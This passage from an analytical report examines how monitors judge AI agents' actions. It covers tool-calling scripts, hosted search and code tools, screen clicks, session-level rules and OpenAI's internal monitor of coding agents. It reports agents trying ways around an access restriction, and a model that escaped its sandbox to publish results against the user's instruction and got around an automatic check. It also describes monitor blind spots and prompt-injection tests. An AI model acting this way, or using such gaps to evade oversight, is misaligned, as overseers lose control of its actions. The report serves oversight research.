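| Chance to block a single reminder | Yes | Yes | No |

When the agent runs the script as one shell command, the record contains the command and the final line of output. It may omit the rows and the list of overdue accounts. It also does not contain the arguments of the reminders, because the script refers to `a["id"]` and takes the actual account number from the data while it runs. To check later whether the agent wrote to the right customers, a reviewer would need the billing system's log.

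A monitor that inspects only tool calls may also miss the suspension step until it runs. If no customer is more than 90 days late today, the script sends reminders but makes no suspension call. Anthropic's proposal for MCP lets agents save working code as functions for later tasks, so next month the agent could reuse the same script with a single line and suspend several customers.

A script also has some advantages for a monitor. With separate calls, the monitor sees 37 account numbers but not necessarily why the agent chose them. The script contains the selection rule, `days_late > 0`, so the monitor can check it once. Keeping the rows out of the model's context also reduces the risk of prompt injection. If a customer had planted instructions in a field of their account record, the model would read them when making separate calls, but the script would not read that field. But a model that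 read the rows might notice that a customer had agreed a payment plan, while this script would send the reminder regardless.

### Calls that come back to the developer

According to the documentation for both products, each call to a developer's tool reaches the developer separately. When Claude's script calls one of these tools, it pauses, and Anthropic sends the developer a request with the tool's name and actual arguments. A `caller` field identifies the script that made the call. The developer's harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the script continues. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes the same arrangement for functions that the developer runs. A script may make several calls at once, but each is still a separate request.

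This preserves most of what a monitor had before. The harness can compare the account and amount with the billing record, log the call, and refuse it. The script runs in an isolated environment on the provider's side, while the monitor and its log stay on the developer's side. The script therefore cannot alter the monitor or the log unless one of its tools gives it access. Scripts in OpenAI's environment have no direct network access or general file system and cannot start other programs, so they can affect outside systems only through the tools the developer has enabled.

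The arrangement is weaker when one of those tools is general-purpose. For example, OpenAI lets scripts call a shell, which brings back the old problem of judging shell commands in the harness. Calls to tools that run on OpenAI's own servers still don't reach the developer's harness.

Developers can also build their own version, in which calls are no longer returned automatically. Anthropic describes a simple design in which the developer's application runs Claude's code directly, with the tools available as ordinary functions. A monitor in front of the code then receives only one action, so the developer has to put the check inside `send_reminder` to check individual reminders. Anthropic warns that this design runs untrusted code outside a sandbox.

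A human reviewer has little time to approve a returned call. Claude's script waits about four minutes for a result, then the call fails with a timeout error and Claude typically tries again. Yuan and colleagues' AEGIS would still accept an approval in the fifth minute, but that would be too late for the script. If the harness sent the approved reminder anyway and then ran Claude's second attempt, the customer would receive two reminders. OpenAI advises developers to design functions so that a repeated call does no further harm.

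A model-based monitor can also use up the time the script was meant to save. Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. At that speed, 37 reminders checked one after another would add about two minutes. AEGIS, which uses fixed rules, took 8.3 milliseconds per call and would add about a third of a second.

OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval. It also tells developers to check arguments and permissions on every call, even when the call comes from a script on OpenAI's servers. In the reminder example, the shop could let scripts use `list_accounts` but not `send_reminder`. The script would return the 37 overdue accounts, and the model would then request the reminders directly. The shop would still avoid most of the cost, which comes from putting 1,000 rows into the model's context, and the model would see the list before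 any reminders went out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

When calls do not come back one by one, a monitor has to judge a script from its text before it runs. No method can do this correctly for every script, because of Rice's theorem (1953). *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its text is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Sends a reminder to a customer who owes nothing" is such a property, so no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether the program has it.

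The argument rests on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose a monitor could always determine from a script's text whether the script would send a wrong reminder. For any program P, one could write a script that runs P without access to any tools and then sends a reminder to a customer who owes nothing. This script sends a wrong reminder if and only if P stops, so the monitor's verdict would also reveal whether P stops. Since this would work for any P, the monitor would have solved the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

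The theorem rules out a monitor that is right about every possible program, but a shop can still use one that rejects any script it cannot judge. For example, the monitor could list the tools that appear in a script and reject it if `suspend_account` is among them, without working out whether the suspension step would ever run. It would also have to reject scripts that generate more code as they run, because the list might be incomplete. This monitor would block some harmless scripts, but it would not have to solve Turing's problem. Developers can also restrict the language in which the agent writes so that the monitor can judge more scripts.

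Alternatively, a monitor can check effects as they occur. When a call to `send_reminder` arrives with an account number and an amount, the harness can look up whether that customer owes that amount, without having to predict the rest of the script. For scripts that act outside the harness, the operating system can similarly check file and network access.

Checks during the run are also limited, because the script may already have done part of its work when a check fails. Suppose the shop allows at most 50 reminders a day and an error in the script makes all 1,000 accounts look overdue. The harness would block the fifty-first reminder, but fifty would already have gone out. Comparing each reminder with the billing record would stop the wrong ones, but only if someone had written that rule.

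### Refusing what the monitor cannot judge

An experiment by Sultan and colleagues shows that a language model can score higher by declining to answer. They gave models 2,328 programs from an international software verification competition and asked whether each program would always stop. A correct answer earned at most two points. A model lost 32 points for wrongly claiming that a program stops, 16 for wrongly claiming that it can run forever, and none for answering "unknown". With one answer per program, the open model Qwen3-32B scored 225. When Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed, its score rose to 2,895.

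The drawback was that 23% of its answers became "unknown". If a monitor had to refuse that many scripts, users would probably switch it off. GPT-5, a stronger model, gave conflicting answers on only 3% of programs, so monitors built on better models may need to refuse fewer scripts. Agreement among ten answers still doesn't prove them correct, since all ten may contain the same mistake.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to single shell commands. It rewrites each command into a standard form, then scores it for its structure, the kind of operation, the files it would touch, and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns. Reading an ordinary system file gets a low score, but writing to one or accessing a file that holds secrets in any way gets a high score. CARE allows commands with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends most of those in between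 to a language model. It blocks some of the in-between commands outright if the evidence is already strong, and also blocks any command that it cannot parse if the command contains signs of high risk.

On its main test, CARE had a false-positive rate of 0.91% and took an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of harmful commands it caught, was 85.64%. Liu and colleagues describe the test set as balanced. If that means equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, the F1 score and false-positive rate imply that CARE missed about 24% of the harmful ones. Removing the language model lowered the F1 score only slightly, to 84.99%.

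CARE does not receive the user's request or any earlier commands. A command to run `remind.py` gives CARE the script's name and location but not its contents, so CARE would have little basis for judging the reminders.

### How well models predict what code will do

A language model that receives the whole script can try to work out its effects. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, measured this ability on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. The models had to state each program's exact result from its code and input, without being able to run it. For each program, Chen and colleagues chose one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one. In one example, a loop runs five times with the first input and 1,002 times with the second, which is about as many times as the loop in the reminder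 script would run.

They also asked for the values of certain variables partway through the long run and just after a loop had ended. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test:

| | High reasoning | Reasoning off or minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Values partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
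| Values just after a loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The drop from 93.0% to 77.0% occurred on identical programs with different inputs. The longer input can also change which branches the program takes and how large its numbers become, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the drop to length alone. The models did far worse on one routine from a widely used software library. They answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly in the best setting and none correctly in the other six settings.

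Intermediate values matter to a monitor because a script can act at any point in its run. A correct final count of 37 reminders would not show that the script had sent them to the right customers. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models and also found cases in which a model gave the correct final output without reasoning correctly about the intermediate steps. Sultan and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 was very good at recognising programs that could run forever, but gave a valid proof for only 41.4% of those it identified correctly.

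None of these figures is an error rate for a monitor. A monitor's task is easier than the one in Chen and colleagues' test in that it does not need to calculate any amounts to see that the reminder script can suspend accounts. It is harder in that Chen and colleagues gave the models the input, whereas a monitor that reads the reminder script before it runs may not have the 1,000 rows. Their programs also came mostly from coding contests, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader.

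Auto mode's fast filter does not reason before it passes a call, so the results without reasoning may apply to it. If its model resembles those in the test, it would often fail to work out exactly what a complicated script does, though it may still recognise the script as risky. Anthropic's published error rates don't show whether this happens, because they do not separate scripts from simpler commands.

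### Blanket permissions for interpreters

A monitor can judge a script only if the harness sends it the script, and many Claude Code users had written rules that let scripts run unchecked. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed any command beginning with `python`, `node` or another interpreter (a program that runs scripts in a given language).

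A rule that lets an agent run Python without approval is much the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files, contact other computers and start other programs. Users may not realise this. Someone who has approved `python test.py` twenty times may allow all Python commands just to stop the prompts, and the rule then covers every Python script the agent writes afterwards.

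Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. Nearly half of active users had given the agent close to unlimited shell access if the figures cover all active users, and about a quarter had if they cover only those who had created a rule. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The figures don't show how many of these users ran Claude Code in a sandbox, where such a rule carries less risk.

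Auto mode sets aside broad rules, including blanket shell access, open-ended rules for interpreters, and rules that let package managers run arbitrary scripts. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, remain in force. Claude Code does not edit the user's settings file, so the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will inevitably be incomplete. Any tool that can start other programs could have the same effect, and if a rule allows a tool missing from the list, that tool's calls would bypass the classifier.

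With the broad rules gone, the command to run `remind.py` goes to the classifier, which can read the script in the agent's earlier tool calls. If a script builds a shell command from pieces, Anthropic instructs the classifier in its prompt to work out the full command and judge that.

The classifier can't do this if one of the pieces comes from a file, a database or a web page that the script reads as it runs. In `remind.py`, it could detect that the script also suspends accounts and flag that as unrequested, but not determine which customers' accounts would be suspended.

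## Screen control and tools run by the model's provider

When an agent runs `remind.py` as one shell command, the shop's harness can at least block the script before it starts. It can't do this when the model's provider runs the tool. The customer sends one request, the model may search the web or run code several times while the provider handles it, and the customer's software then receives the answer with a record of what happened. With screen control, every action reaches the harness first, but only as a click at some position on a screen, and a monitor can learn very little from that. Training can also remove a tool call, when a model learns to do something it once needed a tool for.

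### Searches and code on the provider's servers

Suppose the shop gives its agent a web search tool to look up a carrier's delivery delays. The agent has the customer's name and address in its context. If the shop ran the tool itself, its harness would receive each query and could refuse one that contained an address. If the provider hosts the tool, the query has normally run by the time the shop can read it.

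How much the shop can read depends on the provider. OpenAI returns an entry each time the model runs a search, opens a page or looks for text within a page. The entry for a search usually includes the queries. The answer links to the pages it cites, and a customer can request the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer.

Anthropic's *Server tools* describes an interface in which each hosted call appears as a block with the tool's name and input, followed by a second block with the result. When Claude fetches a page, the result includes the page's text. A search result contains only the page's address, title and age and a field of encrypted content, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. A reviewer who wants to know what Claude read beyond the passages it cites has to visit the page, which may have changed since the search.

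Hosted code leaves a similar record. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a tool that runs Python in a container, a sandboxed virtual machine hosted by OpenAI. If the code fails, the model can rewrite it and run it again until it works, so one request may cover several runs. The response identifies the container and normally includes the code, though the code may be missing, according to *Class ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library. The response includes the program's output only if the customer requested it. OpenAI discards a container's data after the container has been unused for 20 minutes, so a reviewer who wants the files must copy them before then.

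Customers mostly control these tools through settings they choose in advance. OpenAI lets them list up to 100 domains that the search may use or must avoid. They can also restrict the search to cached and indexed results, in which case the model's request should not reach a live website. Anthropic also accepts a list of allowed or blocked domains, and a limit on the number of uses. An entry such as `example.com/blog` works for Anthropic's web search, but web fetch compares only the domain, so the entry never matches an address there and would block nothing if a company put it on its block list.

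Neither company's guide to these tools includes a step for the customer to approve an individual search, and OpenAI's guide to Code Interpreter has none for an individual run. In two situations, however, Anthropic's interface shows the customer a hosted call before it runs. If Claude requests a hosted tool and one of the customer's own tools together, Anthropic holds the hosted call until the customer returns the other tool's result. A long turn can also pause just before a hosted call. In both cases the call runs only when the customer sends the next request, so a harness could inspect the call and stop there. Anthropic didn't design this as an approval step, and developers can't rely on a pause before the call they want to inspect.

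OpenAI offers approval for remote MCP tools, where its servers call another company's server on the customer's behalf. If a call needs approval, the customer's application receives a request before the call runs, and the result appears in the record afterwards. Approval matters more for these tools than for searches, because a remote MCP tool might change a booking or send a message.

The provider can check every hosted call before it runs, because all of them pass through its servers. The agent also has no obvious way to alter the records those servers write. The provider is therefore well placed to look for general signs of abuse, and it can compare traffic across many customers. But it doesn't know which accounts the shop trusts or that the shop forbids addresses in search queries, and the shop has little way to verify the quality of the provider's checks.

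### The same click on two screens

In computer use, the model receives a screenshot and replies with mouse and keyboard actions, which the customer's software carries out. This lets an agent use programs that have no other interface. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an early agent of this kind, trained to view the screen and use a cursor and keyboard as a person would. The current toolset in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* has 17 tools, including `left_click`, `type`, `scroll` and `screenshot`.

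Suppose the shop's accounts program has no tools for agents. An employee asks the agent to prepare a payment of 4,500 euros to a supplier and leave it as a draft. The payment form has two pages. On the first, the button in the lower right corner is "Save draft". On the second, which appears after a click on "Next", the button in the same corner is "Send payment". Whichever page is open, the model writes the same call:

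```
left_click   coordinate: [840, 610]
```

A monitor that receives only this call can't tell a draft from a payment. A `send_payment` tool would put the account and the amount into one request. Here the agent entered them in earlier calls, by clicking a field and typing "4500", then clicking another field and typing the account number. To reconstruct the payment, the monitor needs all of these calls and the screenshots that show which field was active each time. Some calls contain even less, such as Anthropic's `left_click` without a coordinate, which clicks wherever the cursor is.

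A screenshot shows what a click will hit only if it is current. Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click on "Next", a two-second wait and a click at [840, 610]. When the harness receives them, the latest screenshot still shows the first page, with "Save draft" at that position. On the next page, a click there makes a payment, so a monitor that judged the whole batch by the old screenshot would approve the payment. If developers want a person to confirm important actions, Anthropic tells them to check before each action in a batch. Here, the harness would also need to take a new screenshot after "Next" for that check to be useful.

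The screen may also change while someone is deciding whether to approve a click. OpenAI's sample code for a parcel pickup page checks that a proposed click falls inside the one control the agent may use, then checks again immediately before clicking in case the page has moved since the approval. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted relying on remembered approvals, since circumstances can change.

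Screenshots cost money to process and take up storage. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so a monitor that read a new one before each of 100 actions would process 100,000 to 180,000 image tokens. Without screenshots, though, the record can be nearly useless to a later reviewer. Anthropic requires an image only in the results of `screenshot` and `zoom`, and a click can return just "OK". If the harness saved nothing else, a reviewer might find only a pair of coordinates followed by "OK" and be unable to tell which button the agent pressed.

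An agent that controls a desktop can reach whatever is on it, so it matters where the harness runs. Anthropic's reference implementation puts the desktop and the agent loop in the same container. This protects the rest of the computer, but a monitor built into the loop would run in the same environment as the desktop the agent controls. In a desktop example from OpenAI, the software that checks and carries out the actions runs outside the container, and the desktop has no access to the host's files.

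OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra instead write a script that operates the screen. One call can then contain many clicks, with loops and conditions, so a monitor has to interpret both a program and the screens it will act on. In OpenAI's sample, the software prints the script and asks a person to type "yes" before running it. If the script works through a browser library, it may name the buttons it presses. A script that moves the mouse to coordinates is as hard to interpret as the call above, and the later screens don't exist yet when the monitor reads the script.

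### How well models judge screen actions

Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025) built *OS-Harm*, a set of 150 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. The tasks cover harmful requests from users, prompt injections, and harmful mistakes by the agent. The agents they tested, based on models such as o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with many of the harmful requests.

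Kuntz and colleagues used a language model to judge the runs and compared its verdicts with those of people. It reached an F1 score of 0.76 on whether the agent had completed the task and 0.79 on whether it had acted safely. If misses and false alarms were about equally common, a score of 0.79 would mean that the judge missed roughly one in five unsafe runs and that roughly one in five of its alarms was false. That may be good enough for comparing models but is a weak basis for deciding whether to release a payment. The judge also had the advantage of reviewing finished runs, in which the consequences of a click are often visible.

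*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models judge an action before it happens, which is a harder task. People labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, specifically for this task. Training raised the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%, so it still missed about a quarter of them. Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

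In August 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection tests that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In some tasks, tools returned text to the agent, and in others the agent worked in a browser through screenshots. The 72 scenarios, each run ten times, tested whether agents could be made to leak sensitive data, commit financial fraud or give away login details. Trajectory Labs had kept the scenarios from Anthropic, and it connected Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to the same browser tools.

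According to Anthropic, the success rate of the attacks differed between the two kinds of task, and OpenAI's models had higher rates on the browser tasks. Across all tasks, 19.03% of attempted attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when Codex had full access. Turning on Codex's automatic review cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42.

This suggests that screenshots may give attackers an additional opening, but the text and browser tasks were different, so something other than the format could explain the gap. The results for Claude in auto mode don't help confirm the difference, because no attack on it succeeded in either format. Trajectory Labs also built the browser tools itself, as a thin layer, so the results don't cover the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. The tests recorded whether an attack succeeded, which depends on the agent's own resistance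 as well as the monitor's ability to interpret a click.

### Page structure and confirmation steps

Developers can make screen actions easier to judge by giving the agent the structure of a page. The toolset in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* uses the accessibility tree, a description of a page's text, buttons and fields that browsers also provide to screen readers. Each element has a reference, so the agent might read `button "Save draft" [ref_7]` and request a click on `ref_7`. The harness keeps the list that links references to elements, so a monitor can look up the element's label before the click.

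On the payment form, this would remove the confusion between the two buttons. A reference is valid only until the page changes substantially, after which the harness should reject it and make the agent read the page again. If the harness enforces this rule, a click on `ref_7` from the form's first page could not trigger a payment on the second. Enforcement depends on the harness because Anthropic's servers can't detect an outdated reference. Another tool, `form_input`, includes the field and its new value in a single call. The monitor therefore recovers much of the information it would have had from the arguments of `send_payment`.

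With this information, a developer can write rules almost as strict as those for a narrow tool. In another OpenAI sample, the agent has to make a visitor's badge. The software lets it type one specific name into one specific field and press one button, and blocks any other change to the form.

The approach works only where the page has a usable structure. Anthropic lists several exceptions where the agent goes back to screenshots and coordinates, including interfaces drawn as a single image, remote desktops and some content embedded from other sites. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse*, a guide to a widely used browser automation library, also reserves mouse coordinates for such cases. A label is also only as trustworthy as the page that supplies it. The shop can rely on "Send payment" in its own accounts program, but a hostile website could put "Continue" on a button that confirms a purchase.

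Another safeguard is to ask a person before the agent does anything important. An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Computer use*, recommends human confirmation for financial transactions, accepting terms of service and other decisions with real consequences. Some providers also help decide when to ask. Google's *Computer use* describes an internal safety system that checks each action the Gemini model proposes and can mark it as requiring confirmation. The customer's software receives this verdict with the proposed action, so it can still block it.

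OpenAI also attaches pending safety checks to some screen actions. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer said the company's interface had rejected his request because his software had not acknowledged a check. He asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it. A provider can't make a customer take a warning seriously, though one post doesn't show how common this reaction is.

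Confirmation has two weaknesses. Something must first recognise that a click is important, and the guards in *WebGuard* often misjudged this. People may also approve too readily, as the testers in Anthropic's permission study did with most of the dangerous commands. Both problems should be smaller if the shop asks for confirmation only on payments and shows the supplier and amount instead of a pair of coordinates.

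Google's newer models add an intent field to each action to explain the step. This could help a person who reviews the click, but the explanation comes from the agent under review. If the agent has misread the screen, the field may read "save the draft" above a click that sends money. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier to avoid relying on such claims.

### Skills that no longer need a tool

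Sometimes there is no call to inspect because the model has done the work itself. One example in OpenAI's guide to Code Interpreter is solving 3x + 11 = 14, which a current model can do without a tool. The customer can check the code if the model runs Python, but otherwise gets only an answer and whatever explanation the model writes. Similarly, a model with access to OpenAI's web search decides whether to use it, and when it answers from memory, the record contains no page for a reviewer to consult.

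Models can now do much of this work without tools, but not all of it reliably. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol usually predicted the output of short program runs correctly, but it did worse on longer runs and much worse with little or no reasoning. Developers would normally use a code tool for this job. Providers still recommend tools even where models have the underlying skill. OpenAI suggests that GPT-6 Astra's users use Code Interpreter to crop images and read individual pixels, and Anthropic gives Claude a `zoom` tool for small text on a screen.

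Customers can preserve some of the record by requiring the model to call a tool. In a second example, OpenAI's settings require the model to call Python to multiply 4 by 3.82 and take the square root twice. This guarantees that the record includes a calculation, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. Without the call, a reviewer depends on the model's written reasoning, which may be missing or incomplete. For the models that support its current screen tools, Anthropic omits this reasoning by default and provides a summary on request.

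The missing record matters most when the answer is the product, as with a forecast or advice. It matters less when an agent works out a refund internally, because the agent must still call `send_refund` to pay it, and the monitor can calculate the correct amount from the order.

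## Monitors that review whole sessions: OpenAI's internal agents

When an agent pays a supplier through a screen, it uses several clicks and keystrokes, which a monitor has to combine to recognise the payment. Similarly, when an agent works for hours with ordinary commands, the rules may allow each call even if the calls together do something nobody would have approved. OpenAI encountered this problem with the agents its own employees use, and it has built monitors that read those agents' whole sessions.

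### A rule that remembers earlier steps

Suppose the shop's agent makes three calls in one session:

1. It reads `customers.csv`, which holds names and addresses.
2. It compresses that file into `backup.zip`.
3. It uploads `backup.zip` to a file-sharing site.

The shop has good reasons to allow each of these. The agent needs the customer file to answer questions, it compresses files to save space, and it regularly uploads product photos to the same site. A monitor that inspects only the upload finds an ordinary file name and a permitted address. To detect the leak, it also needs a record that the agent read the customer file.

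The monitor needs to store only whether the agent has read the customer file during the session. It allows uploads until the first read and blocks them for the rest of the session.

| Call | Check on the call alone | Customer file already read? | Rule with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `customers.csv` | Allow | No | Allow, and change the answer to "yes" |
| Compress it | Allow | Yes | Allow |
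| Upload `backup.zip` | Allow | Yes | Block |

The rule is crude, because once the agent has looked at the customer file, it can't upload even a product photo for the rest of the session. But the rule stops the leak, and a developer can test it completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. One of his examples is almost the rule above: no message may leave after the program has read a file. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data. Schneider showed that a rule must therefore meet three conditions:

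- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. If P(s) means that the sequence s obeys the rule, and P(s) is false for some finite s, then P is also false for s followed by anything else.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If P(s) is false, there is some number i for which P is already false of the first i steps of s.

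Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. Roughly, a safety property forbids some bad event, and any violation occurs at a definite point in the sequence. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind cannot enforce any other kind of rule. The ban on uploads is a safety property because a violation can be identified when the upload happens.

The shop might want a rule that "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one," but this rule fails the third condition. However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay with its next call, so there is never a definite point at which it has broken the rule. The shop could instead require the refund within 50 steps. The monitor could then stop an agent that was about to exceed the limit, but this would not pay the customer. A limit in seconds would also be a safety property, but Schneider pointed out that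 a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions has more options.

The rule "Nothing the agent publishes may depend on customer data" fails the first condition. An agent could upload one product photo if a certain customer is in debt and a different photo if not. Neither photo contains customer data, but anyone who knows the arrangement learns about the debt. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare the actual run with one in which the customer owed nothing. Schneider noted that monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter rule, which may also block harmless runs. The ban on all uploads after a read is one such rule.

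Like Anderson, Schneider assumed that every step reaches the monitor and that the program can't alter the monitor. He also assumed that the monitor can stop the program. Whoever writes the rule faces the question of whether the monitor can tell what an action will do. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it, and that a ban on sending has to cover them all. Nobody can be confident of having listed every way that an agent with a shell could send a message.

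A language model used as a monitor may recognise an upload that nobody thought to list. It can also try to judge where a sequence is heading, but this is a guess. After the second call in the example, the agent has read a file and compressed it, which is also how an ordinary backup begins. A monitor that stops the agent at this point will stop real backups too. If it waits for the upload call, it has to act before the call runs. A monitor that reads the session afterwards can't enforce the rule.

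### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews employees' sessions with coding agents within 30 minutes after they end, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). It runs on OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking model and looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules. It gives each suspicious session a category and a severity level, and people investigate the cases it passes on.

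These agents are hard to monitor because they can access some of OpenAI's internal systems, can read the documentation and code of certain safeguards, and may try to change those safeguards.

The monitor receives the user's and developer's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice for auto mode. If the record contains a list of jobs, OpenAI's monitor can check whether job abc123 belonged to the user, but it also reads any hostile text the agent has read and any excuse the agent has written. OpenAI includes the chain of thought because, as its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains, monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This advantage lasts only as long as models write down the reasoning that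 matters.

Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 produced alerts of moderate severity, many of them because employees had provoked bad behaviour to test the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as a model that coherently schemes against its developers. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups, went unmonitored.

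IT Brief UK describes a case in which an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. The review came too late to interrupt that session, but it led to new wording that made such incidents less frequent, though it did not end them.

### What the alert counts leave open

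A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions is at most about one per 10,000, so the monitor's false-positive rate at the moderate level can't have been much above 0.01%. But OpenAI could have achieved a rate that low simply by setting a high threshold for alerts, which would also have made the monitor miss more real cases.

Nobody can calculate the false-negative rate from these counts, because the total number of violations is unknown. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 alerts were genuine and unprovoked. Those 500 could be 90% of about 556 violations or 5% of 10,000, and OpenAI would have published the same figures either way. The zero at the highest level could also reflect missed cases. If three sessions had deserved that rating and the monitor had an even chance of recognising each, it would have missed all three about one time in eight. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure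 false negatives with confidence on real traffic.

The monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported. This is only limited evidence that it misses few violations. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports, and people mostly notice blatant violations, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find. The monitor also scored perfectly on an exercise in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI cautioned that the exercise was in several ways easier for the monitor than real sessions.

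A reader of OpenAI's announcement made a similar objection, calling employees' reports a low bar and asking how the monitor would handle behaviour meant to evade it. A researcher who worked on the monitor replied that a model would first have to work out how to evade it. He expected the monitor to catch that planning, because current models' reasoning was readable and they seemed to have little control over it. He added that testing the monitor against concealed reasoning was a high priority. His argument is reasonable for models whose reasoning is readable, but it weakens if that changes.

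Another reader asked why anyone should trust OpenAI's latest model to report on itself, since a scheming model might not report what it saw. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion. He still preferred to rely mainly on the strongest models, because most of the misbehaviour seen so far came from an excessive drive to finish the task. He added that several monitors, including older models, check every session. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, monitors its internal use with weaker models than the ones being watched. A weaker model may be less likely to share a stronger one's hidden aims, but it may also fail to understand what the stronger one is doing.

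Another objection was that a future model trying to evade oversight could learn from such announcements how closely OpenAI monitors it. The researcher thought it was more important to make monitoring standard in the industry, since he believed other companies were doing less. A capable model might assume it was being monitored anyway.

Publishing a coverage figure also lets outsiders check it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. Diario TI reports that the researchers found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. This is a hundred times the unreviewed share OpenAI gave in March, though for a later period. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system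 in pilot review* adds that they found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the researchers it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

Better estimates of the miss rate will require knowing how many cases there were to catch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the monitor. Outsiders will also do some of this work. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which had tested auto mode for Anthropic, agreed in November to place a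 team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team is to examine, among other claims, whether models have tried to subvert oversight during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

### A model that kept trying

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. The company gave some employees monitored access, observed behaviour it had not seen in earlier tests, and paused the deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains what happened.

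Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. This model often kept trying to get past them, and sometimes succeeded. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. The user had told it to post results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit to a public GitHub page. It spent about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox, then published its result.

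OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and several later record-holders cited it. The leak probably did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. A review half an hour after the session would have been too late to prevent it. The model spent an hour working on a way out, so a monitor that detected this during the session would have had time to intervene.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, and the model found a way around it. OpenAI uses the case to explain why approving single actions was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something the user would not have approved. A monitor therefore has to assess the outcome the steps are leading to.

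This is a relatively easy case for a monitor, because the model stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the check. A monitor that read this text would not have had to infer the intent from the actions. The case therefore shows the value of reading the whole session, but it doesn't help much in predicting how well a monitor would do against a model that didn't state its aims.

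### The trajectory monitor and its replay test

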